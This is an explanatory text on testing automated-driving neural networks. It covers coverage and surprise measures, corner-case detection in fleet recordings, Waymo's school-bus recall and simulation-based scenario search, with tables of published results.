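Say the network classifies an image as a pedestrian. If the image is at distance 3 from the nearest pedestrian in the training data, and that pedestrian is at distance 6 from the nearest cyclist, the surprise is 3/6, or 0.5. If the image were at distance 9 from the same pedestrian, the surprise would be 1.5, which suggests that the image is unlike the pedestrians the network learned from.

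A steering network has no classes, so Kim and colleagues use a second version for it. They estimate how densely the training traces lie around the new one, $\hat f(x)$, and take the negative logarithm:

$$LSA(x) = -\log \hat f(x).$$

A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. If the range from zero to an upper limit is divided into equal intervals, coverage is the share of intervals that contain the surprise value of at least one test. The limit is necessary because surprise has no maximum, and an image of static would be very surprising but useless as a road test.

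They compared the measures on a DAVE-2 steering network, using 5,614 ordinary test images and then adding 2,100 that DeepXplore had altered:

| Measure | Ordinary images | With altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 79.6% | 83.1% |
| k-multisection coverage, 1,000 sections | 33.5% | 37.9% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Surprise coverage | 30% | 76% |

Adding the altered images hardly changed neuron coverage but more than doubled surprise coverage. Most of that increase came from the 700 images with changed lighting. On Chauffeur, neuron coverage also barely rose, from 22.1 to 22.8 per cent after 3,000 altered images.

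Surprise also had some connection with errors. On digits and small photographs, the networks were less accurate on ordinary test images with high surprise than on those with low surprise. This is better evidence than a rise in coverage, because nobody had altered these images to cause mistakes. The comparison did not include road images, though, and *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, still listed the relationship between surprise and natural errors as future work.

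The result depends heavily on the layer the tester chooses. Kim and colleagues measured how often an adversarial digit, designed to fool the network, was more surprising than an ordinary one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. For one attack, the density version achieved 99.5 per cent with the first layer they tried but 38 per cent with the last hidden layer, where the adversarial digits were usually less surprising than the ordinary ones.

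Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, identify another weakness. If the training data contain a single odd image nearly identical to the new one, the distance between them is close to zero, and so is the surprise. For example, if the network classifies one scooter rider in the training data as a pedestrian, the next scooter rider could look familiar. Ouyang and colleagues therefore compare the new image with the centre of several neighbours instead of a single neighbour.

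### Full coverage with a failure left over

A very small test set can satisfy neuron coverage. Starting from 12 road images, fewer than a camera records in half a second, DeepXplore reached 100 per cent neuron coverage of each steering network in about 12 seconds or less. That figure excludes the fully connected layers, which Pei and colleagues left out because some of their neurons are very hard to activate.

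The detector with the score $0.4a + 0.6b$, which misses pedestrians in the lane, has one neuron for a person's shape, one for a roadside position and one for the score. A pedestrian at the roadside sets all three to 1, so a single test, which the network passes, gives full neuron coverage. A pedestrian in the lane activates only the shape neuron, so testing that case adds no coverage. A measure that counts pairs of neurons would at least register the new combination of shape without roadside position.

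Rambo is a larger example. In its largest part, 100 ordinary images activated 97 per cent of the neurons, so a coverage-guided search had few left to activate. Rambo as a whole still failed on 4,112 foggy images.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They deliberately raised coverage by adding a term that rewards varied neuron activity to existing attack programs. Raising coverage exposed fewer failures, made the images less natural and biased the predictions towards particular classes. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and Its Application to Test Generation*, Abrecht, Akila and colleagues (2020) likewise concluded from computer vision experiments that high coverage does not show that a test set is sufficient.

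One explanation is that an idle neuron is often easiest to activate with an odd pattern unrelated to the task. Programmers add a branch to a conventional program because they want different behaviour there, but a neuron may not have a separate purpose, and the network's output usually depends on many neurons together.

### Whole layers and newer networks

Defenders of the approach accept much of this criticism but argue that it applies to counting neurons one by one. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) instead measure how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed and vary together. They report that their measure tracks the diversity of a test set and helps to find errors. In principle, it handles the pedestrian in the lane better, because only the combination of outputs is new in her case. But a diverse test set can still miss the failure that matters,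 so a correlation with diversity is not enough to predict safety on the road.

Another defence of such measures is that they can help select training data even if they are poor evidence of safety. Kim and colleagues retrained networks with 100 altered images chosen from narrower or wider ranges of surprise. The widest range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons, which provides some support for choosing varied images but does not show a consistent advantage.

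The driving evidence is also old. DAVE-2 has 1,560 neurons and turns one image into one steering angle. A driving network of 2025 or 2026 may use a transformer, take input from several cameras and lidar, and output a trajectory. None of the driving experiments by Pei, Tian or Kim and their colleagues involved such a network, so they don't show how well any of these criteria would work on one.

Testers must also choose how to count the neurons in a transformer, because it applies the same neurons to every patch of an image. If they average over the patches, the measure may not reflect small objects. If they treat each patch separately, 1,000 neurons on 2,040 patches count as more than two million.

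Networks with memory pose a further difficulty. One part of Chauffeur combines information from 100 consecutive images. When Tian and colleagues altered single images in different ways, the sets of active neurons in this part barely differed, with a median distance of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Epoch, which processes one image at a time, the median distance was 0.67. Testers of a network with memory would probably have to alter whole sequences of images.

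### A percentage for one trained network

When developers replace the network, the tests' coverage of neurons changes, because the new network has different neurons or the old ones respond differently, while their coverage of weather and traffic combinations stays the same. Ma and colleagues ran the same 10,000 digits through three networks of related design and measured boundary coverage of 43.3, 9.1 and 8.6 per cent, even though the tests were equally varied each time.

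Retraining has a similar effect even if the layout stays the same. In the four-neuron example, new weights might raise neuron 4's output for the road at dusk from 0.45 to 0.55. Coverage at a threshold of 0.5 would then rise from 50 to 75 per cent with no new tests. Coverage could also stay at 50 per cent if the tests activated neurons 3 and 4 instead of neurons 1 and 2, so an unchanged figure does not mean that the tests still exercise the same part of the network.

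Boundary coverage and surprise depend on the training data as well as the network's weights, so a change to either can alter them. If developers add foggy images to the training set, the recorded ranges of the neurons' outputs may widen to include the values they produce in fog. The same foggy tests would then add less to boundary coverage, even if the network still steers badly on them.

Developers can also raise the percentage by removing neurons. If they delete neuron 3 because it contributes almost nothing, two of the remaining three neurons are active and coverage rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A team that changes its network can keep the test images but has to run them again, recalculate the coverage, and state the threshold, the layers and any training ranges with the result.

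## Finding corner cases in recorded and live driving

A fleet in service can supply the test images that lists of conditions and counts of neurons do not. It records all day, including situations nobody thought to list. In late 2025, Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). At an average of 20 mph, that is 100,000 hours of driving. With one camera per car taking ten images a second, the fleet would produce 3.6 billion images a week. People can label only a tiny fraction of them, so engineers need a way to choose which ones.

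### From a recording to a test case

A program scores each recording for how unusual it is. Engineers keep the clips with the highest scores, and people label their contents. Suppose one clip shows a man on an electric scooter whom the network classified as a pedestrian. An engineer describes the scene in terms of the operational design domain (ODD), such as "dusk, dry road, scooter at 12 mph beside parked vans", so that colleagues can look for similar clips or rebuild the scene in a simulator. The developers put some of the scooter clips in the training set and others in the test set. After retraining, they run the network on the new test clips and all the old ones, because retraining can cause errors in scenes the network used to handle correctly.

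Training and test clips should come from different drives. A scooter that is in view for five seconds appears in 50 almost identical images. A network trained on 25 of them will probably get the other 25 right, even if it fails on the next scooter.

Breitenstein and colleagues point out that the same detectors can run in the car as a warning system. A detector in the car has only a fraction of a second, while one running on recordings can take hours and can also use what happened next. For example, if the car braked hard two seconds after an image was taken, that image is worth checking even if nothing in it seems odd.

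### What the different scores respond to

One kind of score uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary streets should rebuild a bear less accurately than a car, so a large reconstruction error suggests something new. But the error may be small for a plain grey mattress, because it resembles the road, and large for the leaves of an ordinary tree, which are difficult to rebuild.

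Breitenstein and colleagues consider reconstruction less useful than other methods for unknown objects. They mention a related method by Lis and colleagues, in which one network labels each pixel of a photograph and a second network draws a street from those labels. If the first network labels a bear as road, the drawing shows an empty road, and comparing it with the photograph reveals the bear.

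Bolte and colleagues used prediction error over time, which reveals sudden movement but not stationary objects. It can also reveal dead pixels, because they stay in place while the rest of the image shifts as the car moves.

Other scores measure the network's uncertainty. The simplest method compares the network's highest percentage for any class with a threshold. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network several times, with different neurons switched off at random each time. An ensemble runs it through several separately trained networks instead. If five runs give an object 90, 20, 70, 40 and 80 per cent for "pedestrian", the average is 60 per cent, but the wide spread is a warning. The spread gives no warning when all five runs give the same wrong answer.

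Distance in feature space can reveal snow or a foreign city even when the network labels every object correctly and with high confidence. But it may also flag a strangely coloured sunset that does not affect the drive, or miss a small object if the features summarise the whole image.

If a car has several kinds of sensor, their outputs can also be compared. The camera and the lidar disagree about the van with the printed woman, so the clip gets a high score even if the camera network's confidence is high. However, this check misses a child hidden from both sensors by heavy snow, and poor synchronisation can make the sensors disagree about a car that both have recognised correctly.

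Breitenstein and colleagues mostly advise against training a detector on examples of corner cases, because the detector may then find only cases like those examples. They make an exception for faults that vary little, such as overexposure and dead pixels.

### A detector for unknown objects and unfamiliar conditions

Schmidt and colleagues, who define corner cases by low density in the training data, combine two of these methods. Their detector uses uncertainty to find unknown objects and feature density to find changes that affect the whole image.

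To find unknown objects, Schmidt and colleagues use two existing open-world segmentation networks, which outline known objects and can also mark something as unknown. U3HS is a convolutional network and Prior2Former (P2F) is a transformer. Both calculate an uncertainty for every pixel and group nearby uncertain pixels into unknown objects. Schmidt and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures of a frisbee and a bear, and refer to earlier papers for measurements.

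For changes to the whole image, the detector uses a grid of features from inside the segmentation network. If the grid has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $z_{c,r,k}$ is the value of feature $c$ in row $r$ and column $k$, the average for that feature is

$$a_c = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{r,k} z_{c,r,k}.$$

The averages for all the features form a list $a$ that describes the image. The nearest-neighbour version of the detector then finds the training image whose list is the 50th closest, $a_{(50)}$, and calculates

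$$s_{KNN} = -\|a - a_{(50)}\|^2.$$

If that neighbour is at distance 3, the score is −9, and if it is at distance 10, the score is −100. The detector flags any image whose score is below a chosen threshold. Because the score uses the 50th neighbour, a single odd training image cannot make a similar new image look familiar, as it could with the surprise measure.

The other version fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the training averages and uses the mixture's density at $a$ as the score. As a baseline, Schmidt and colleagues averaged each network's uncertainty over all pixels.

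They trained the networks on Cityscapes and tested whether the scores could separate ordinary Cityscapes images from five other sets. The first column of figures in the table gives the share of ordinary images that the Gaussian mixture wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the unusual ones. The other columns give the AUROC (50 for random guessing), which is the probability in per cent that a randomly chosen unusual image gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

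| Unusual images | Ordinary images flagged (mixture) | AUROC, mixture | AUROC, nearest neighbour | AUROC, U3HS uncertainty | AUROC, P2F uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads (IDD) | 0.79% | 99.78 | 99.76 | 9.51 | 70.16 |
| German roads (A2D2) | 0.59% | 99.86 | 99.85 | 37.02 | 18.50 |
| Bad weather and night (ACDC) | 0.33% | 99.89 | 99.90 | 29.52 | 44.87 |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 4.53% | 99.07 | 98.92 | 44.58 | 49.65 |
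| Cityscapes with added fog | 64.11% | 84.50 | 85.12 | 50.22 | 66.01 |

Both density methods do far better than average uncertainty, but some of their near-perfect scores may come from recognising a different camera. Most of Cityscapes was filmed in Germany, as A2D2 was, yet the mixture separates the two sets of images almost perfectly. Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that differences between cameras affected the results. The rainy images are altered Cityscapes images, so the score of 99.07 on them is better evidence that the method responds to weather.

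Even a false-alarm rate of 0.79 per cent creates a lot of checking work when corner cases are rare. If 100 images in a million are unusual, the detector finds 95 of them but also flags about 7,900 ordinary ones. People checking the flagged images would find one unusual image in about 84.

### Light fog and small obstacles

The AUROC of 84.50 for fog is an average over three densities. Schmidt and colleagues also measured how well the two networks segmented the foggy images, using mIoU, which compares the predicted and true regions for each class and is 100 for a perfect match. The second column of the table follows from the usual model of fog, in which a share $e^{-\beta d}$ of an object's light remains after $d$ metres.

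| Fog density $\beta$ | Light left after 50 metres | Clear images flagged | AUROC | mIoU, P2F | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 78% | 84.25% | 67.81 | 75.79 | 58.81 |
| 0.01 | 61% | 44.82% | 87.21 | 73.64 | 56.18 |
| 0.02 | 37% | 6.96% | 98.50 | 68.49 | 51.89 |

Schmidt and colleagues argue that the fog their detector misses does little harm. They report a correlation of 0.97 between P2F's mIoU and the share of clear images flagged, but calculate it from only three points. An average over all pixels may also hide a larger drop in performance on distant pedestrians, who fade most in fog and occupy few pixels.

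The next experiment by Schmidt and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the argument. They added computed fog to Lost and Found, a set of road images with small obstacles such as lost cargo. They kept the original labels and measured how well the two networks found the obstacles. Average precision is 100 if every obstacle pixel has a higher uncertainty than every ordinary pixel. The false-alarm columns give the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels.

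| Fog density | Average precision, U3HS | False alarms, U3HS | Average precision, P2F | False alarms, P2F | AUROC for the fog itself (mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 26.1% | 66.6 | 16.8% | – |
| 0.005 | 51.7 | 45.4% | 67.6 | 16.0% | 60.5 |
| 0.01 | 49.6 | 43.8% | 68.2 | 15.3% | 70.3 |
| 0.02 | 50.1 | 40.8% | 69.6 | 17.6% | 88.2 |

The lightest fog nearly doubled U3HS's false alarms, although the mixture could hardly distinguish that fog from clear weather. So fog can go undetected and still make small obstacles harder to find. But P2F's average precision rose slightly as the fog thickened. Real fog might affect P2F differently, since it also brings wet roads and headlight glare, which the computed fog may not reproduce.

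Dense fog was also harder to detect on Lost and Found than on Cityscapes. Detecting 95 per cent of the foggy images meant also flagging 47.8 per cent of the ordinary ones, compared with about 7 per cent on Cityscapes. One likely reason is that the mixture was fitted to Cityscapes, so it rates even clear Lost and Found images as unusual.

Averaging features over the whole image makes small faults hard to detect too. Schmidt and colleagues covered parts of Cityscapes images with white boxes of 20 sizes, from 0.7 to 11.9 per cent of the image. Detection improved steadily with box size. They left out smaller boxes because the method did not detect them reliably. A square covering 0.7 per cent of a Cityscapes image is about 121 pixels wide, so dirt on the lens could hide a pedestrian 34 pixels tall without triggering the detector.

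### Errors made with high confidence

The AUROC of 9.51 for U3HS on Indian roads is much worse than guessing. When an Indian image was paired with a Cityscapes image, the Indian image had the lower average uncertainty about nine times out of ten. A team that sent the most uncertain images to its labellers would have sent mainly the familiar Cityscapes images.

Schmidt and colleagues give three explanations: the networks' uncertainty outputs were designed for small unknown objects, training included no OOD images, and averaging discards where in the image the uncertain pixels lie. If U3HS did segment the Indian roads badly, which the low uncertainty does not prove, the score would not have revealed the errors.

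The same can happen with a single object, such as a person on an electric scooter, who looks much like a pedestrian from the waist up. If the network's uncertainty is as low for the rider as for a pedestrian, any threshold that flags the rider also flags most pedestrians. An ensemble trained without scooters may not help either.

To find errors that a network makes with high confidence, testers need evidence other than its confidence. If the network mistakes a rider for a pedestrian, the rider will soon be much further along than predicted, so a program that compares predicted and actual positions can flag the clip. Hard braking, a passenger's complaint or a traffic citation can also lead engineers to a recording that none of the uncertainty scores flagged.

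### Datasets and searches in words

Public datasets of difficult driving usually concentrate on one kind of difficulty. Lost and Found covers small obstacles, ACDC covers fog, rain, snow and night, and IDD covers Indian roads. A detector can do well on each and still fail when an obstacle lies on a foggy road, so the foggy version of Lost and Found is useful. Large collections of fleet recordings can contain such combinations, but someone still has to search the recordings for them.

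Vision-language models allow engineers to search recordings with a sentence. Such a model learns from pictures with captions. It turns an image into a list of numbers $v$ and a sentence into a list $t$, and training brings matching pairs closer together. For a query such as "person on an electric scooter at dusk", a program ranks the images by

$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The network under test does not have to be uncertain, and nobody has to label every image first. The engineers do have to think of the query, however, so the method suits a search for more examples of a known problem better than a search for unknown ones.

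A query for "school bus with its stop arm out" would return thousands of clips in which the car behaved correctly. To find the fault, engineers have to combine the images with the car's speed and search for clips in which the car drove on before the arm had folded back.

### Waymo cars at stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Human drivers break these laws about 42 million times a year, according to a survey-based estimate in Education Week (2026). A stopped school bus is a common situation with a clear rule, so developers have good reason to test it.

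In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars broke the rule because new software affected existing features. These features kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and they had not caused the problem before. The software, released on 20 August 2025, used a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With these predictions, a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

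The first case Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued too early. Waymo found the case by monitoring its own fleet. In October, its engineers traced the cause while studying a rise in such events.

Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). CBS News describes the Atlanta case, in which a driverless car went around a stopped bus and passed its stop arm near students who were getting off.

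Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported 12 citations and no collisions that it attributed to this behaviour. The school districts counted more incidents. Atlanta had reported six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November, according to the district's letter, quoted in School Bus Fleet. Some cars still had the old software until 17 November, so these five do not show that the fix failed. By 1 December, however, Waymo had received a 20th citation, the district told CBS News.

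The district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when students were getting on and off buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district said Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this area. Checking that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars and the human drivers each encountered and how many they passed.

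In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend operations after documented violations. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

### Violations after the update

Education Week reports that on 19 December, a Waymo car in Austin moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus that had its stop arm out.

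NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another incident, which unfolded differently from the one in the recall report. On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided Austin street and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

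The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise driverless cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

This preliminary account shows that the car had stopped correctly and moved off after a person gave it the wrong answer, but it does not establish the probable cause. A test of the driving software alone would not include that person. The NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

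Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with Austin ISD to collect data on different light patterns and conditions (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Such data could help if the cars have trouble recognising certain signals, but would not by itself correct a car that recognises them and drives on.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency cited a "large number" of reported incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA's summary gives neither the number of incidents nor a rate. Because the period after the update was longer than the period before it, most incidents could have occurred after the update even if the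 cars had improved.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo also promised to answer NHTSA's questions. The query was still open in late November 2026.

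### Testing the bus stop again

These scenes would have scored low on most of the detection measures, because a yellow bus is a familiar object in American recordings and a parked one is easy to predict. The image may be ordinary at the moment the car starts to move too early.

A useful test therefore has to continue until the bus has folded in its stop arm and switched off its red lights. A test that ends when the car stops will miss the fault in the August software. Testers also have to repeat the test after any change to the prediction software, even if nobody has changed the rules for school buses.

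The incidents suggest which conditions to vary:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Direction of the bus | Same as the car, opposite |
| Road | Undivided, with a turning lane |
| Signals | Red lights only, red lights and stop arm |
| Other drivers | Wait, pass the bus |
| Students | None visible, boarding, crossing |
| Remote assistance | Not contacted, correct answer, wrong answer |

These values give 144 combinations. A pairwise set needs at least nine tests, but a simulator could easily run all 144, each with several distances and light patterns. One third of the combinations include a wrong answer from remote assistance. To pass those, the car would need a way to reject the answer, for example by staying stopped while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm.

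## Searching for corner cases in simulation

The attributes in the bus-stop test have only two or three values each, but distances and speeds vary continuously, and a car may fail only within a narrow range of values. A search program uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one, so it can run more of its tests near the conditions that make the car fail.

### The search loop

The tester chooses a kind of scenario, such as another car cutting in, and lists the quantities that the program may vary. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, call such a description with parameter ranges a logical scenario. The program fills in exact values and repeats this loop:

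```
tested = []
failures = []
params = random_values()
while time_left():
    drive = simulate(params, driving_system)
    score = lowest_time_to_collision(drive)
    tested.append((params, score))
    if crashed(drive):
        failures.append(params)
    params = propose_next(tested)
```

The search program needs a score that distinguishes a near miss from an empty road, because both end without a crash. A common score is time to collision (TTC), the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

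Suppose a slower car cuts in $g$ metres ahead, and the tested car is travelling $\Delta v$ metres per second faster. The other car keeps its speed. The tested car reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it crashes if

$$g \le 0.5\,\Delta v + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2 \cdot 6}.$$

The search program does not have this formula and has to find the crashes by simulation:

| Test | Gap | Speed difference | Lowest TTC | How the program chose the values |
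|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 5 m/s | 5.5 s | At random |
| 2 | 20 m | 10 m/s | 1.5 s | At random |
| 3 | 15 m | 8 m/s | 1.4 s | At random |
| 4 | 15 m | 10 m/s | 0.7 s | Gap from test 3, speed difference from test 2 |
| 5 | 12 m | 10 m/s | 0 (crash) | Test 4 with a shorter gap |

In test 5, the car is still closing at 4 metres per second (9 mph) when it hits the other one.

Time to collision (TTC) is undefined when the car ahead is faster, because the gap is growing. All such tests are scored as equally safe, so the program has no basis for choosing where to search next. TTC also fails to detect when a car stops for no reason and never moves again.

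### Four ways to propose the next test

Random sampling chooses each test without using the results of earlier ones. If the gap ranges from 5 to 50 metres and the speed difference from 0 to 15 metres per second, about 13 per cent of random tests in the example end in a crash, so there is little need for a more sophisticated method. But if a crash also required each of four other parameters to fall within a particular tenth of its range, only about one random test in 75,000 would end in a crash.

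Evolutionary search keeps the most dangerous tests, combines their values and makes small random changes, as in tests 4 and 5. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out that this method is a heuristic. Two dangerous tests may well combine into a harmless one, and nothing guarantees that the search will reach the most dangerous values.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts a score for any untested values and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then simulates a test that the model predicts to be dangerous or is very uncertain about. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) uses a related approach, choosing promising tests with a learnt model of cause and effect and simulating only those.

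Such models take time to train. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) reports 12-hour runs of several search programs, including SAMOTA, which trains models to predict test results. SAMOTA spent 5.7 of its 12 hours on work other than simulation, compared with 0.7 hours for random testing. Over all runs, SAMOTA found 8 distinct kinds of failure and random testing found 10. The researchers had adapted SAMOTA to a different simulator and driving system, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

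Reinforcement learning trains a second network to control the other road users moment by moment and rewards it when the tested car comes close to a crash. It suits scenarios with too many parameters for the other methods, such as those that specify the complete paths of several vehicles.

| Method | What it needs | Where it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Only the parameter ranges | Failures that occupy a tiny part of the ranges |
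| Evolutionary search | A score that changes gradually, and many simulations | Around the first failure it finds, or where all scores are equal |
| Bayesian optimisation | A score and a small number of parameters | Many parameters, or sudden changes that the model smooths over |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward and a long training run | Tricks that earn the reward, such as ramming the tested car |

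### SafePlanner and the comparison with combinatorial testing

*Comparing two systematic approaches for testing automated driving* explains that combinatorial testing uses values the tester fixes in advance, while a search looks for the critical values. In the cut-in example, a team might test gaps of 15, 25, 35 and 45 metres with speed differences of 1, 4, 7 and 10 metres per second. None of the 16 combinations leads to a crash. However, a search that varies only the gap and the speed will never try rain, which a combinatorial set would include.

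The two methods can also inform each other. *Analysing experimental results obtained* uses searches on two automatic emergency braking systems to investigate how many parameters it takes to produce a crash. The answer indicates whether a combinatorial test set needs to cover pairs, triples or larger combinations of parameters.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined the methods to test the planner of Baidu's Apollo 7.0. The planner assigns every situation to one of 14 modes, such as lane following or emergency stop. Its code allows 80 transitions between modes, including transitions from a mode to itself. The team used 30 of them, partly because the simulator's map lacked details that the others required. They also defined 32 types of behaviour for one other vehicle, such as cutting in from the left while braking. Combining these with the transitions gave 712 starting scenarios.

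An evolutionary search then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. Its score was a weighted sum of three averages over the drive,

$$\text{score} = \omega_0\, d_{obs} + \omega_1\, d_{lat} + \omega_2\, \theta,$$

where $d_{obs}$ is the distance to the other vehicle, $d_{lat}$ the tested car's distance from the centre of its lane, and $\theta$ its angle to the lane. The test oracle reported a failure if the car crashed, stood still for too long, did not reach its destination in time or did not complete an emergency stop.

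SafePlanner found 520 failures in 20,635 tests. Manual analysis traced them to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At least 407 of the failures involved no collision, so a test oracle that detected only collisions would have missed most of them.

In one failure, the car missed its turn because the simulator's lanes were eight centimetres too far apart for the planner to find a path from one to the next. The planner changes lanes only if the centres of the two lanes are no farther apart than half their combined width plus 0.3 metres. For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit is 3.8 metres, but the simulator's lanes were 3.88 metres apart. Another failure occurred when the car chose a new route after its front had crossed a stop line. The planner treats a stop sign as a wall across the road and removes the wall only in its stop-sign mode. Planning a new route had switched it to lane-following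 mode, so the wall remained and the car waited forever. The team patched four of the causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

This planner consists of explicit rules and optimisation steps, so code coverage is more informative for it than for a neural network. The tests exercised 83.63 per cent of the functions and 63.22 per cent of the decisions in the code that the team counted. One stage, in which the car creeps into a junction before turning right, never ran because the car, as configured, was always going too fast to enter that stage.

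To measure the effect of each method separately, Kim, Han and colleagues ran four versions of the program for nine hours each. The complete program found ten distinct faults. The version with systematic scenarios but no search found seven, as did the version with the search but random scenarios. Random testing alone found four. The article mentions no repeat runs, so a difference of three faults may be partly luck.

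### Many copies of one failure

In the cut-in example, gaps of 11.9 and 11.8 metres will produce crashes just as test 5 did. An evolutionary search that selects for low scores can spend the rest of its run producing such crashes. In an analysis cited by Li and colleagues, the program DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios with 52 crashes, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that should not have affected the tested car's driving.

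BehAVExplor counters this by also rewarding new behaviour of the tested car. It divides each drive into one-second windows and summarises quantities such as speed and heading by their average, range and other statistics. A clustering program sorts the windows into ten groups of similar behaviour, so a drive becomes a series of group numbers. The distance between two drives $A$ and $B$ is

$$d(A,B) = \frac{H(A,B) + |\,n_A - n_B\,|}{\max(n_A, n_B)},$$

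where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the two series and $H(A,B)$ is the number of places in which they differ over the length they share. For the series 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 4, 4, the distance is $(2+2)/6$, or 0.67. BehAVExplor keeps a test that did not fail as a starting point for new ones if it is more than 0.4 from all earlier drives, or if it came closer to a failure than the test it was made from.

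Rewarding novelty alone would fill the collection with unusual but harmless drives. The program therefore gives each stored test an "energy", which rises when its variants fail and falls a little every time the program selects it. The program selects high-energy tests more often and changes them only slightly. It makes large changes to low-energy tests, such as giving the other cars new routes.

Cheng and his co-authors tested Apollo 6.0 on four driving tasks and averaged the results of five 12-hour runs. Each cell gives the number of failures, followed by the number of distinct kinds:

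| Task | Random testing | Search without diversity | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through a junction | 37.8 / 6.2 | 68.8 / 6.0 | 63.6 / 9.4 |
| Left turn | 34.4 / 4.8 | 87.8 / 4.6 | 78.0 / 8.0 |
| Following a lane | 15.6 / 4.4 | 58.8 / 4.0 | 50.2 / 5.6 |
| Changing lanes | 38.6 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 3.4 | 51.6 / 5.6 |

(For the last cell, the article prints a total of 61.6, but the parts add up to 51.6.)

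Without the diversity measure, the search found far more failures than random testing but fewer distinct kinds of failure in all four tasks. A team that compared the methods by number of failures would have chosen the one that found the fewest kinds. The researchers decided by hand which failures were distinct, and they gave Apollo the true positions of all objects, so the results do not include failures caused by perception errors.

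Diversity measures do not always make a search better than random testing. Sorokin (2024) added a diversity score and fresh starting points to NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm. These changes reduced its disadvantage, but it still covered the failing inputs no better than random testing did. A search may find its first crash quickly and still miss many of the conditions under which the system fails.

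### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In the cut-in example, a shorter gap always gives a lower score, so the search moves towards gaps of only a few metres. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the tested car needs a gap of more than 13.3 metres to avoid a crash. Stronger braking, at 8 metres per second squared, would reduce this to 11.25 metres with the same reaction time. A crash at 12 metres is therefore a fault that better braking would correct, but at 6 metres no car could stop in time. About three quarters of the crashes from random sampling would happen even with the stronger braking, although steering into a free lane might prevent some.

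Li and colleagues collected figures from analyses of earlier test programs:

| Test program | Crashes | Share not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting points, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 78.6% |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 32.3% |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 24.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 256–290 | 5.9–36.7% |

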